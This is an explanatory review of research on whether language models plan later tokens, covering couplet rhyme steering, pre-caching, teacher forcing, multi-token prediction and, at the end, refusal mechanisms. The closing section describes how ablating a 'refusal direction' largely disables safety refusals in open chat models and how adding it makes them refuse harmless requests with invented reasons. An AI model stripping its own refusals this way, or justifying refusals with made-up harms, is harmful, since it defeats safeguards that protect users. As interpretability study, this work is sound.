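An article comes one token before its noun, but the last word of a couplet may be eight or more tokens away when the second line begins. To test whether the Qwen3 models plan that far ahead, Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines on 43 topics and had them write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time.

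Its method looked different from Haiku's. In one example, the first line ends in "stayed" and the model writes "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model shows little sign of a planned ending when it begins this line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and pick up the "-ayed" sound, which helps select "laid". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two words too soon. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

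The researchers next tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they reversed and tripled the features for its rhyming sound and multiplied those for another couplet's sound by seven. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. This is a substantial effect, since these models normally rhyme only about 60 percent of the time, and it meets the definition of forward planning.

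To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original lines and the lines written under steering, then had the model supply it again while steered towards the new rhyme. If the model had composed the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, that line should produce the rhyme more often than the original does. Which line the model completed made no difference, even though steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, in the larger models by more than random sampling would.

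They did find some planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the largest model wrote that word, and seemed to help produce the phrase "in the night". Boosting this feature during an ordinary story could turn "She saw a cat" into "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the largest model, only about 10 percent of outputs were coherent, contained the intended word, and adapted the preceding words to suit it.

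### Steering in 23 models

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Llama3 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, on ten groups of rhyming words. For each model and pair of rhymes, they built steering vectors from average hidden states, as described earlier, and used the layer and position where steering worked best.

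Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The main exceptions were two small base models that already rhymed poorly. In one couplet, the first line ends in "a bird's wing" and the model normally continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Their test for backward planning removes more of the context. They delete the whole first line and the last word of the second, turn off the steering, and have the model fill in the missing word. Only the rest of the second line can then lead the model to the rhyme. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. With lines written under steering, models produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they produced the original rhyme with normal lines. On this basis, Maar and colleagues call implicit planning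 a universal mechanism that is present from 1 billion parameters up.

A shared topic could explain part of this result. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness or stars, so the second line will be too, and "light" is then a natural ending whether or not the model planned it. Steering partly controls for this, because the first line then belongs to a different rhyme group from the one being steered toward. But Maar and colleagues average the "-ight" vector over many lines that end in that sound, so it may encode some of their usual topics as well as the sound.

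The test also removes only one word. With "golden" still in place, "light" is an easy guess, so a model could pass by preparing the rhyme only a word or two ahead. Their closer study of Gemma2-9B suggests that the model does much of this preparation late in the line. In four couplets, they examined a point where the steered and unsteered versions diverge, such as "every trick" against "sun and rain". Two attention heads (components that copy information between positions) accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually contribute much to the output only near the end of the second line. This resembles the late look-up that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3.

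Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". At the end of a question that called for one noun, they steered the model towards the other. The answers shifted partway towards the new noun, and the proportions of "a" and "an" shifted with them in all 23 models. This agrees with the article experiments and extends them to many more models.

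Their version of the "is" or "are" task gave weaker evidence. They asked Gemma3-27B questions whose answer was either 1 or 3, and steered it towards the other answer. In one direction, the verb changed in 52.8 percent of cases but the number never did. In the other, the verb changed in 9.4 percent and the number in 9.0 percent. If the steering had replaced a planned number, the number should have changed along with the verb, so in the first direction it may have only switched the grammar between singular and plural. The best evidence comes from one question about keys, whose correct answer was 3. Steering made the model write "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time, but it never wrote "1" when the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering. For that question, the steering seems to have changed the answer itself.

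### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Haiku encoded the planned words at the newline. Ma and Rui tested whether 14 open models also encode the rhyme there, and whether they use it. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

They began with linear probes that predict the final word of the couplet. If a model prepares the rhyme at the newline, a probe there should do better than one at the first token of the second line. The newline probe clearly did better in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, its advantage rose from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero.

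The activation patching experiment used pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". It replaced the hidden state at the newline of one with that of the other and tested which word the second line rhymed with. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at layer 33 redirected the rhyme in 63 percent of samples. In the other 13 models, replacing the state at the newline had almost no effect at any layer.

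Replacing the newline's hidden state at one layer might leave the same information intact at other layers, so Ma and Rui also replaced its hidden states at all layers together. This redirected 67 percent of samples in Gemma-3-27B, 1 percent in Qwen3-32B and 2 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe could read the rhyme at the newline in all three models, but replacing the hidden states there made much difference only in Gemma.

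The other large models relied on the last word of the first line. Replacing its hidden states at all layers redirected about three quarters of samples in both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Gemma-3-27B relied first on the last word and then on the newline. Replacements at the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of their effect around layer 30, just as replacements at the newline began to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. When they let information about the new rhyme pass only through those five heads, 57 percent of samples changed, which is about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer.

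Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline works well in Gemma3-27B, and in Gemma2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In Gemma2-9B they identified a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is active at the newline after a couplet's first line, when the model still has to produce a rhyme, but not at the newline after the second line. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B is not active at the newline, and steering at the newline doesn't work in that model.

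Even Gemma3-27B doesn't need the newline to rhyme. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues prevented the second line from attending to either the newline or the first line's last word alone, and stopped rhyming only when they blocked both. So the model can get the rhyme from either one. In Qwen3-32B, too, the unchanged last word may outweigh the altered newline. Ma and Rui's results show that the newline does not control the rhyme in that model while the last word is intact, but the model may still use it to some extent. They also used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 63 percent figure is 48 to 78 percent.

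### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for a feature that promoted a later word and that, when suppressed, would remove that word and change both the next token and at least one token in between. They found none. The features promoting "habit" made a difference only at the last step, where cues about sound combined with cues from "had to grab". By their criteria, Gemma improvised its completion of the couplet, whereas Haiku had planned for it.

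They then applied the same procedure to 60 short programming problems that the chat-trained version of the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and reached no conclusion on the other 36. In some of those, the later token had already appeared in the prompt, so a feature promoting it might only reflect what the model had read. In others, suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

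One of the planning cases involves sorting a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as element 1. The model calls a sorting function, names the list, and adds a comma before specifying the element. A feature promoting "1" is active before the model writes the comma. Suppressing this feature makes the model close the bracket instead, so the "1" never appears and the program sorts by the wrong element. The later "1" leads the model to write the comma, just as "accountant" leads it to write "an".

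Another case is less convincing. The model writes a formula for tetrahedral numbers that contains the factor (n+2), and Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for "2" to a feature in the first layer at the word "find" in the prompt. In the usual wording of this problem, "find" comes before "tetrahedral number". A hidden state cannot depend on later words, so the state at "find" could not have encoded which formula was needed. Suppressing the feature did change the program and remove the "2", but the feature may have had a more general role. Their criteria do not rule this out, because they require only that the intermediate tokens change.

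They also ran the base model, before chat training, on the 24 problems classified as improvised or planned. It solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In the tetrahedral problem, it had a feature for the right token, but also a competing feature for a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. When they suppressed the competing feature, the base model wrote the right formula. They infer that chat training improves how a model selects among plans it could already form. The difference in success rates isn't enough to show this, because the planned problems may be harder.

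### Is planning universal or rare?

Maar and colleagues call planning universal, Hanna and Ameisen call planning several tokens ahead rare, and Ma and Rui find an active planning site at the newline in only one of 14 models. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups changed different things and counted different results as success.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Effect on the later word | Effect on the words before it |
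|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words, at the newline | Injected word ended the line in 70% of cases | Adapted in several examples, no rate given |
| Hanna and Ameisen, articles | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for the expected noun, before the article | Not the outcome measured | Probability of "an" rose and fell with the features |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for the rhyming sound, end of first line | New rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models | Changed, but no better suited to the new rhyme |
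| Maar and colleagues, couplets | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Hidden state at the last word or newline | New rhyme about as often as a normal rhyme, in most models | Favoured the new rhyme about as much as normal lines favour theirs |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Hidden state at the last word or newline | Last word: redirected in most models. Newline: only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for particular later words | Couplet: no plan found. Code: planned word removed in 13 of 60 problems | Changed in those 13 problems |

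The position of the intervention matters most for the claim about forward planning. Replacing the hidden state at "fright" with the one from "fear" in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt. This will affect any model that can rhyme, including one that doesn't use the first line's rhyme until it chooses the last word of the second line. The same applies to steering at the last word of the first line, which is where Maar and colleagues' method works in every model. Their high success rates therefore show that models use the first line's rhyme, but provide little evidence about when they start preparing for it. An effect at the newline is more informative because the newline has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved the rhyme there before starting the second line.

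The groups also looked for different kinds of plan. Anthropic's researchers found features for individual words in Haiku, while most of the work on open models concerns a sound that many words share. When Maar and colleagues steered towards one word within a rhyme group, "night" or "light", the word's probability changed by at most 20 percent in Gemma2-9B and 50 percent in Gemma3-27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. Nainani and colleagues count only features that promote the exact later word, so if Gemma-2-2B had stored the "-it" sound at the line break without favouring any word, they might have classed that as improvisation.

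The results on backward planning are the hardest to reconcile, because both groups studied Qwen3 models and got different answers. This is probably because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model produced the last word. The model could get the rhyme from either source, which would make any small contribution from the middle of the second line hard to see. Maar and colleagues removed both sources, so their test can detect a slight bias in the wording, and they counted any effect above chance. Both results can be correct if the wording of the second line is somewhat biased towards its rhyme, perhaps mostly in the last few words, but the model does not need that bias to complete the rhyme.

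How far ahead a model prepares also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures the statistical relationship between a model's earlier hidden states and its later decisions. The relationship weakens quickly with distance when the model generates text from a formal grammar, but stays strong when it has to find a path. This is only a correlation, but it fits the pattern in the intervention studies. A model has to anticipate a noun to get its article right, but it can write several words of a line of verse without a rhyme in mind and still end on one.

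The evidence for planning one token ahead is strong and comes from several methods and model families. For whole lines, Claude 3.5 Haiku provides the only detailed case of a chosen word shaping the wording from the start. Planning generally increased with model size in these studies, so weak planning in a model with 14 billion parameters is little evidence that much larger models also plan weakly.

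A small change to Maar and colleagues' test would help settle how early the preparation begins. They could keep only the first three or four words of a steered line and have the model finish the line many times without steering. If the new rhyme still came up more often than expected by chance, even for rhyme groups with no typical subject matter, the model must have been preparing for it from the beginning of the line.

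## Does training push models to prepare for later tokens?

Standard training can push a language model to prepare for later tokens, even though the model learns only to predict each next token in existing text. Each prediction draws on hidden states from earlier positions, so training can also shape those hidden states to improve later predictions.

### How a later prediction shapes an earlier hidden state

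At each position i of a training text, the loss is ℓᵢ = −log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training adds up the losses over all positions and computes the gradient, which is how the total would change with a small change in each of the model's weights. It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the total.

Suppose the text is "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". When the model predicts "accountant", it can attend to earlier words such as "financial". The loss on "accountant" therefore depends on the hidden state at "financial", and training adjusts how the model computes that hidden state so that "accountant" becomes more likely. This adjustment may not help the model predict "records", the next word after "financial".

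In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) make this precise by treating the weights as if each position i had its own copy, θᵢ. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the full gradient is the sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs with j ≥ i. The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, and the terms with j > i improve predictions at later positions.

Training could produce hidden states that carry information about later tokens in two ways. Wu and colleagues call it "pre-caching" when the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. They call it "breadcrumbs" when the information that best predicts the next token also happens to help later. A model that only leaves breadcrumbs would have computed the same things even if later predictions had never mattered.

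They separate the two by training models without the j > i terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to help a later prediction. Breadcrumbs can therefore still occur, but training does not reward pre-caching. The myopia gap, the loss of the best myopic model minus that of the best ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss for a given kind of model and text.

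### How much pre-caching helps

Wu and colleagues first built a task that is very hard without pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. If it is on, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀). A two-layer model can do this by computing sin(10xₙ) as soon as it receives xₙ, although the result is useless for the current output, and adding up the stored values later. If it computes the sines only once the switch is on, it has to compute all ten at once in a single layer.

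With p = 0.1, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.016 and the myopic model 0.97, while always answering zero would give 1.26. With p = 0.01, any given sine has about a 90 percent chance of never being needed, yet the ordinary model's loss was only 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. A linear probe also recovered sin(10xₙ) from the ordinary model's hidden state after the first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship.

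Ordinary training can therefore produce pre-caching when a task requires it, but natural text seems to require much less. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic model, and 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier positions. Breadcrumbs alone thus provided about 94 percent of the benefit of context. The remaining gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11 percent less probability than the ordinary model did.

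The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a text, where there is little earlier text to use and it could put all its computation into the next token. It fell behind as the text went on. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that took its earlier hidden states from the ordinary model, so it could use all its own computation for the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model seems to lose very little accuracy on the next token by helping with later ones.

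Wu and colleagues then studied larger models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Among models with at least 70 million parameters, the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with size, and they concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest ones. This agrees with the intervention studies, where planning also tended to increase with size. But training the Pythia models from scratch would have taken too much data, so they started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training. Part of the gap may therefore come from myopic training disrupting what a model has already learned, and larger models may have learned more that can be disrupted.

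The small gap in GPT-2 is weaker evidence against planning than it looks. Training on 64-token passages can't reward preparation for anything further away. The loss is also averaged over all tokens, and couplets and similar cases are a tiny share of most text, so a model could plan ahead in those cases with almost no effect on the average.

Pre-caching also differs from planning. In the sine task, the model stores a value for later calculations without predicting any later output. Conversely, some planning needs no pre-caching. A representation of "accountant" at the word "is" helps the model choose "an" as the next word, so even myopic training would reward it. The same representation remains available when the model writes the noun. Myopic training would not reward choosing a rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line if the choice doesn't affect the next word. This may be one reason the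 evidence for planning is much stronger for articles than for whole lines of verse.

### When the training text gives the answer away

Even where preparation would reduce a later loss, the model may learn an easier way to reduce it. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own output, a method called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this can remove the pressure to plan.

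Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning the right plan in the first place. This differs from the more familiar complaint that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of error at each token, an answer of 200 tokens will contain a mistake about 87 percent of the time, but the model may still have learned a good plan that it sometimes fails to carry out.

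They demonstrate this with a simple path-finding task. Several paths lead out from a central start node and never meet. The model receives the start node, a goal at the end of one path and a shuffled list of all the connections, and has to write out the path to the goal. Suppose the paths from node 7 are 7–12–6–59 and 7–31–4–18, and the goal is 18. The only difficult step is the first, where the model has to choose 31 rather than 12. The easy way to get it right is to work backwards from 18 to 4 to 31.

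Under teacher forcing, the model can predict most of the path without working backwards. When it predicts 4, the training text has already supplied 31, and the list of connections contains only one step onwards from 31. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the losses on later tokens such as 4 still send gradients back to earlier hidden states, but those gradients are close to zero.

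So the first step is the only token from which the model can learn to look ahead. This is hard because getting only part of the backward search right doesn't improve the model's prediction. If the search takes five steps and the model could try ten different operations at each, only one of the 100,000 combinations gives the right first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under assumptions of this kind, the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

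In their experiments, models trained on 200,000 graphs fitted the training data perfectly, but in new graphs they found the right path only about as often as if they had picked one at random. This was true of small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a different kind of network. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Models trained to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, solved the task. So the networks were able to find the path, but the order of the tokens had kept them from learning how.

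The couplet experiments fit this argument quite well. In training, a model predicts the last word of a couplet's second line with the rest of that line already given. It can learn to rhyme by using the end of the first line only when it predicts that word, which is roughly what the Qwen3 models do.

However, the people who wrote the training text often did plan ahead. If a poet chose "rabbit" and then wrote towards it, the words leading up to it depend partly on that choice, and a model that guesses the rhyme early will predict them better. "An" is an extreme case, because it depends on the first sound of the next word. Teacher forcing therefore most weakens the reward for planning where the earlier words would be the same whatever came later. In the path-finding task, the first node depends entirely on the goal, so planning would still be rewarded, but the model fails to learn it.

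*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that small changes let models learn the task while still using teacher forcing. One is to hide or replace some of the supplied path during training, so that the model sometimes has to follow two or more connections at once. Another is to set the goal at a random node along the path instead of at the end, and a third is to mix graphs of different sizes. Frydenlund argues that these changes all help by giving the model easier versions of the same search to learn from. They don't all prevent the shortcut, so the shortcut alone can't explain the failure.

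The same paper questions whether the task tests planning. In some of its experiments, the model only had to pair the first node of each path with the last, in a fixed order, so it had no path to choose. It usually failed at this too, so the hard part seems to be tracing a path through a shuffled list.

None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the graphs grew, so the difficulty remains. But the original failure came from an unusually uniform dataset, in which every example was equally hard. Natural text contains dependencies of every length, and a model can learn to anticipate the word after next before it learns anything harder. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that teacher forcing would also produce models that write poor stories, introducing a conflict without a planned resolution. They did not test this, and Frydenlund's results make it less likely.

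### Predicting several tokens at once

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried to encourage preparation more directly by replacing the supplied part of the path with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. Some models then solved the easier graphs, and they learned the nodes closest to the goal first, as if working backwards. On most graphs, though, the models could not even fit the training data.

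Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next n tokens from every position. If xₜ is the current token, the loss becomes

Lₙ = −Σₜ Σᵢ log P(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ), with i running from 1 to n.

With n = 1, this is the ordinary loss. The model has n output heads that share most of its layers. Each head is a further layer that predicts the token at a particular distance. After training, developers can remove every head except the one for the next token, and the model then generates text in the usual way.

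Gloeckle and colleagues offer two arguments, which they describe as speculation, for why training a model to predict several tokens at once should help. One concerns choice points, where the text could continue in several ways and later tokens depend on which it takes. Before a choice point, both the choice and its consequences are hard to predict, but afterwards the consequences are easy. With three heads, a choice point accounts for six hard predictions in the loss, because the model has to predict the choice from the three positions before it, the next token from two of those positions, and the one after that from one. An ordinary token accounts for three. With n heads, the counts are n(n+1)/2 and n, so choices that shape the rest of the text get more weight.

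The other argument uses information theory. Let H(X) be the uncertainty about the next token X, H(Y) the uncertainty about the token Y after it, and I(X;Y) the information they share. Ordinary training aims to reduce H(X) = H(X|Y) + I(X;Y). Two-token training aims to reduce H(X) + H(Y) = H(X|Y) + 2I(X;Y) + H(Y|X). H(Y|X) comes up again at the next position, so the main change is that the shared information counts twice. This puts more weight on predicting X correctly when X matters for what comes after it.

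On programming problems, the smallest models did worse with multi-token training than without it, but a 13-billion-parameter model solved 12 percent more problems with it on one benchmark and 17 percent more on another. Predicting more tokens didn't always help. On the second benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0 percent of problems at the first attempt with ordinary training, 33.8 percent when trained to predict four tokens at once, and 30.7 percent with eight. On multiple-choice tests of general language ability, the four-token model did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

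Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, found less benefit. They compared several training objectives in models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained mostly on educational web pages. At the largest size, ordinary training beat the parallel heads on seven of nine standard benchmarks. They think predicting exact tokens several places ahead is too hard to help training. In a small model with 16 heads, the loss rose steadily the further ahead a head predicted.

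In their alternative, the model only has to rank upcoming tokens by how soon each will appear. At 7 billion parameters, this method beat ordinary training on seven of the nine benchmarks. Models trained this way also solved path-finding problems on graphs where the other objectives failed. This fits the probing evidence, in which probes could read broader properties of the text further ahead than exact words. A model may learn more from predicting something about later text that it has some chance of getting right.

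### Separate guesses and joint forecasts

The parallel heads have another weakness as a way to encourage planning. Suppose a sentence is equally likely to continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", and treat each word as one token. The first head should give "New" and "Los" a probability of ½ each, and the second should do the same for "York" and "Angeles". Because the heads predict independently, together they give "New Angeles" a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼, the same as "New York". Half the total probability goes to "New Angeles" and "Los York", even though both heads have reached their lowest possible loss.

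Predicting each later token with a separate head causes no errors in the finished text if the model writes one token at a time, but it does affect what the hidden state has to contain. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) gives an example with seven binary digits. The first four are random. The last three copy the first three if the fourth digit is 1, and flip each of them if it is 0. Just before the fourth digit, each later digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so separate heads can only guess, and the hidden state could discard the first three digits without making their predictions worse. To predict the later digits jointly, the model has to narrow them down to the two possible endings, so the hidden state has to keep the first three digits.

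DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses a design that predicts later tokens in order. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes it as a chain of small modules. Each module combines the previous module's output with the vector for the correct next token, then passes the result through another transformer layer to predict one token further. A module that has received "New" can therefore predict "York" and rule out "Angeles". According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), other large models, including MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next, use the same architecture.

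DeepSeek-V3 predicts two tokens at a time, and much of the appeal is speed. An extra module proposes the second token, and the main model checks on its next run whether it would have written the same one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the main model accepts 85 to 90 percent of these proposals, which makes it write 1.8 times as fast. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of 80 to 90 percent in practical use.

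These rates are weak evidence of how much information the main model's hidden state contains about the second token. The module receives the correct token in between and can attend to everything before it, so it may compute much of the prediction itself. Ahn and colleagues criticize the design on similar grounds as a way of enriching hidden states. They argue that training puts less pressure on the main model to encode information for the extra layers if those layers can attend to the whole text again.

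In their own method, the extra component is a single attention layer that receives only one hidden state from the main model and the correct tokens in between. Any other information it uses about the earlier text must come from that hidden state. With small models, this method solved path-finding graphs with two paths of five nodes, two paths of ten nodes, and five paths of five nodes. The parallel heads solved only the smallest of these graphs, and DeepSeek's design also performed poorly.

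The extra demand can make next-token prediction worse. When Ahn and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on web text, adding one further token to the forecast raised the next-token loss from 3.062 to 3.100, and adding four raised it to 3.119. They had not tuned the method for ordinary text, so better settings might shrink the difference. But some increase is plausible, since a hidden state has limited room and ordinary training seems to use little of it for later tokens.

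### Do multi-token models plan further ahead?

Better scores don't show that a model plans. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that multi-token models may still learn shortcuts that bypass the rules of a task. Gloeckle and colleagues did show that the training changes the shared layers and not just the heads. They removed the extra heads from a four-token model and fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on difficult programming problems, and it still did better than a model trained only to predict the next token. But the shared layers may have learned something useful other than planning.

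*Internal Planning in Language Models* directly compares the hidden states of paired small models with the same architecture, one trained with the ordinary loss and one with parallel heads. The researchers compressed the hidden states from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for the final hidden state behind each later token. They then measured how much information the prompt's code contains about the later codes.

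In both kinds of model, this relationship faded quickly on formal grammar but lasted on path-finding. Multi-token training slowed the fading only slightly. On short paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node the model had to find than about the first, which would make sense if the models were working backwards from the goal. This also happened with ordinary training, so next-token prediction must be able to reward looking ahead on some tasks.

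The researchers also tested whether the models encode correct answers they don't give. Each graph contained two correct paths and one that did not reach the goal. For problems a model had solved, the researchers divided the amount of information its prompt code carried about the unused correct path by the amount it carried about the wrong path. A ratio above 1 means the model encodes the unused correct path more strongly than the wrong one.

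| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, but neither training method is consistently better. The multi-token model did better on long paths, in both ratio and accuracy. A model that chose one of the three paths at random and then followed the connections would be right about two thirds of the time, so the next-token model's 60 percent accuracy suggests it had barely learned to choose. This resembles the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan describe, and predicting several tokens seems to have helped here. On short paths, where both models had learned the task, predicting several tokens made no clear difference.

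The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model do not differ consistently. That seems right for their experiments, but it is limited evidence about large models, because Gloeckle and colleagues found benefits mainly in models much larger than those tested here. These correlations also don't establish whether a model uses what it encodes about an unused path.

### What an ordinary model can already predict

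If multi-token training makes a model better at predicting distant tokens, it may have created a new ability or only made an existing one easier to use. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues at Apple (2025) argue that models have much of the ability before this training.

In one experiment, a model with no multi-token training is given the question "what is two plus two?" followed by several meaningless placeholder tokens. At the placeholders, the correct later tokens of its usual answer, "two plus two equals four", appear among its 200 most probable candidates. After the model is fine-tuned with special mask tokens in place of the placeholders, the correct later tokens appear among the top ten.

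For the main experiments, they froze every weight of Tulu3-8B, an open chat model, and added a small number of new weights that operate only at the mask tokens, so the model's ordinary predictions did not change. They also trained a small network that chooses each new token based partly on the previous one, which avoids the "New Angeles" problem. With eight mask tokens, the model could propose up to nine tokens in one step, then check them in the next step against what it would normally have written.

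On average, 3.17 tokens per step passed the check. The average was 5.35 for programming problems and 5.22 for school mathematics, but only 2.52 for one set of chat prompts and 1.91 for questions about obscure facts. Samragh and colleagues attribute the high figures to how predictable code and mathematics are. The method still gave a reasonable speed-up when they cut the added weights in each layer to the smallest possible size (rank 1). They think this supports the view that the original model already contains substantial knowledge about future tokens.

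The few added weights could hardly teach a model arithmetic or programming, so most of the ability must come from the frozen weights. But the model may not have worked out the later tokens by the end of the prompt. Each mask token passes through all of the model's layers and can attend to the whole prompt, so the model could compute the answer there. When the model generates text normally, it has no mask tokens and may not do that computation until later. Letting the mask tokens attend only to the last prompt token would better test what that token's hidden state contains.

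The Apple experiment therefore shows what an ordinary model can compute about later text when prompted to, which may be more than it computes when writing normally. Training a model from the start to predict several tokens seems to add to this ability. Gloeckle and colleagues report that the extra prediction heads are much more accurate in a model trained with them from the start than in a finished next-token model that has them added later. This suggests that the longer training changes what information the shared layers provide, although the heads themselves are also trained for much longer.

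Samragh and colleagues also ran their method on collections of harmful requests. On one, HarmBench, 3.51 tokens per step passed the check, well above the figure for ordinary chat. They don't discuss why, but the most likely reason is that the model often refused, and refusals use stock phrases. A model can predict the next few words of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" without representing the answer it would otherwise have given.

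## What is a refusal based on: the request, or the answer the model expects to give?

A chat model's first words could depend on several things it has represented by the end of the prompt. One is the wording of the request, such as the word "kill" or "bomb". Another is a harm judgment, the model's internal estimate of how harmful the request is, which can take meaning and context into account. The model may also have formed a refusal plan, an internal tendency to refuse that researchers can measure before the reply begins. It may also have an anticipated answer, a representation of what the response would contain if the model complied.

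A plan to refuse may come from a harm judgment, which could itself rest on the request's wording or on the answer the model anticipates. "How do I shoot a bride in low light?" contains an alarming phrase but is a harmless question about photography. Now suppose someone asks "What does page 12 of the Harrow notebook say?", and this invented notebook was in the model's training data, with an abusive verse on page 12. Nothing in the question's wording is alarming, so to decline before writing any of the verse, the model would have to recall it, or at least something about it, before starting to reply.

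### The refusal direction

Much of the research on refusals builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. From the resulting candidate vectors, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on other instructions while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

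This vector is called the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues removed it from a model's hidden states, the model largely stopped refusing harmful instructions, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B normally answers a question about the health benefits of yoga with a list, but with the vector added, it declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

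That reply has two possible explanations. The vector may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, in which case the stated reason was roughly the real one. Or it may have made the model refuse, and the model then wrote a reason to fit. The method can't distinguish these, because the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and answered nearly all of the harmless ones. The difference between the two averages could therefore represent harm, refusal or both.

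Describing refusal as a single direction also turned out to be a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests missing necessary details. The directions differ, but steering along any of them has much the same effect on how often the model refuses, both when it should and when it shouldn't. So different reasons for refusing seem to work through a shared mechanism. That mechanism probably doesn't represent harm itself, since missing details don't make a request harmful.

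### Separating harm from refusal

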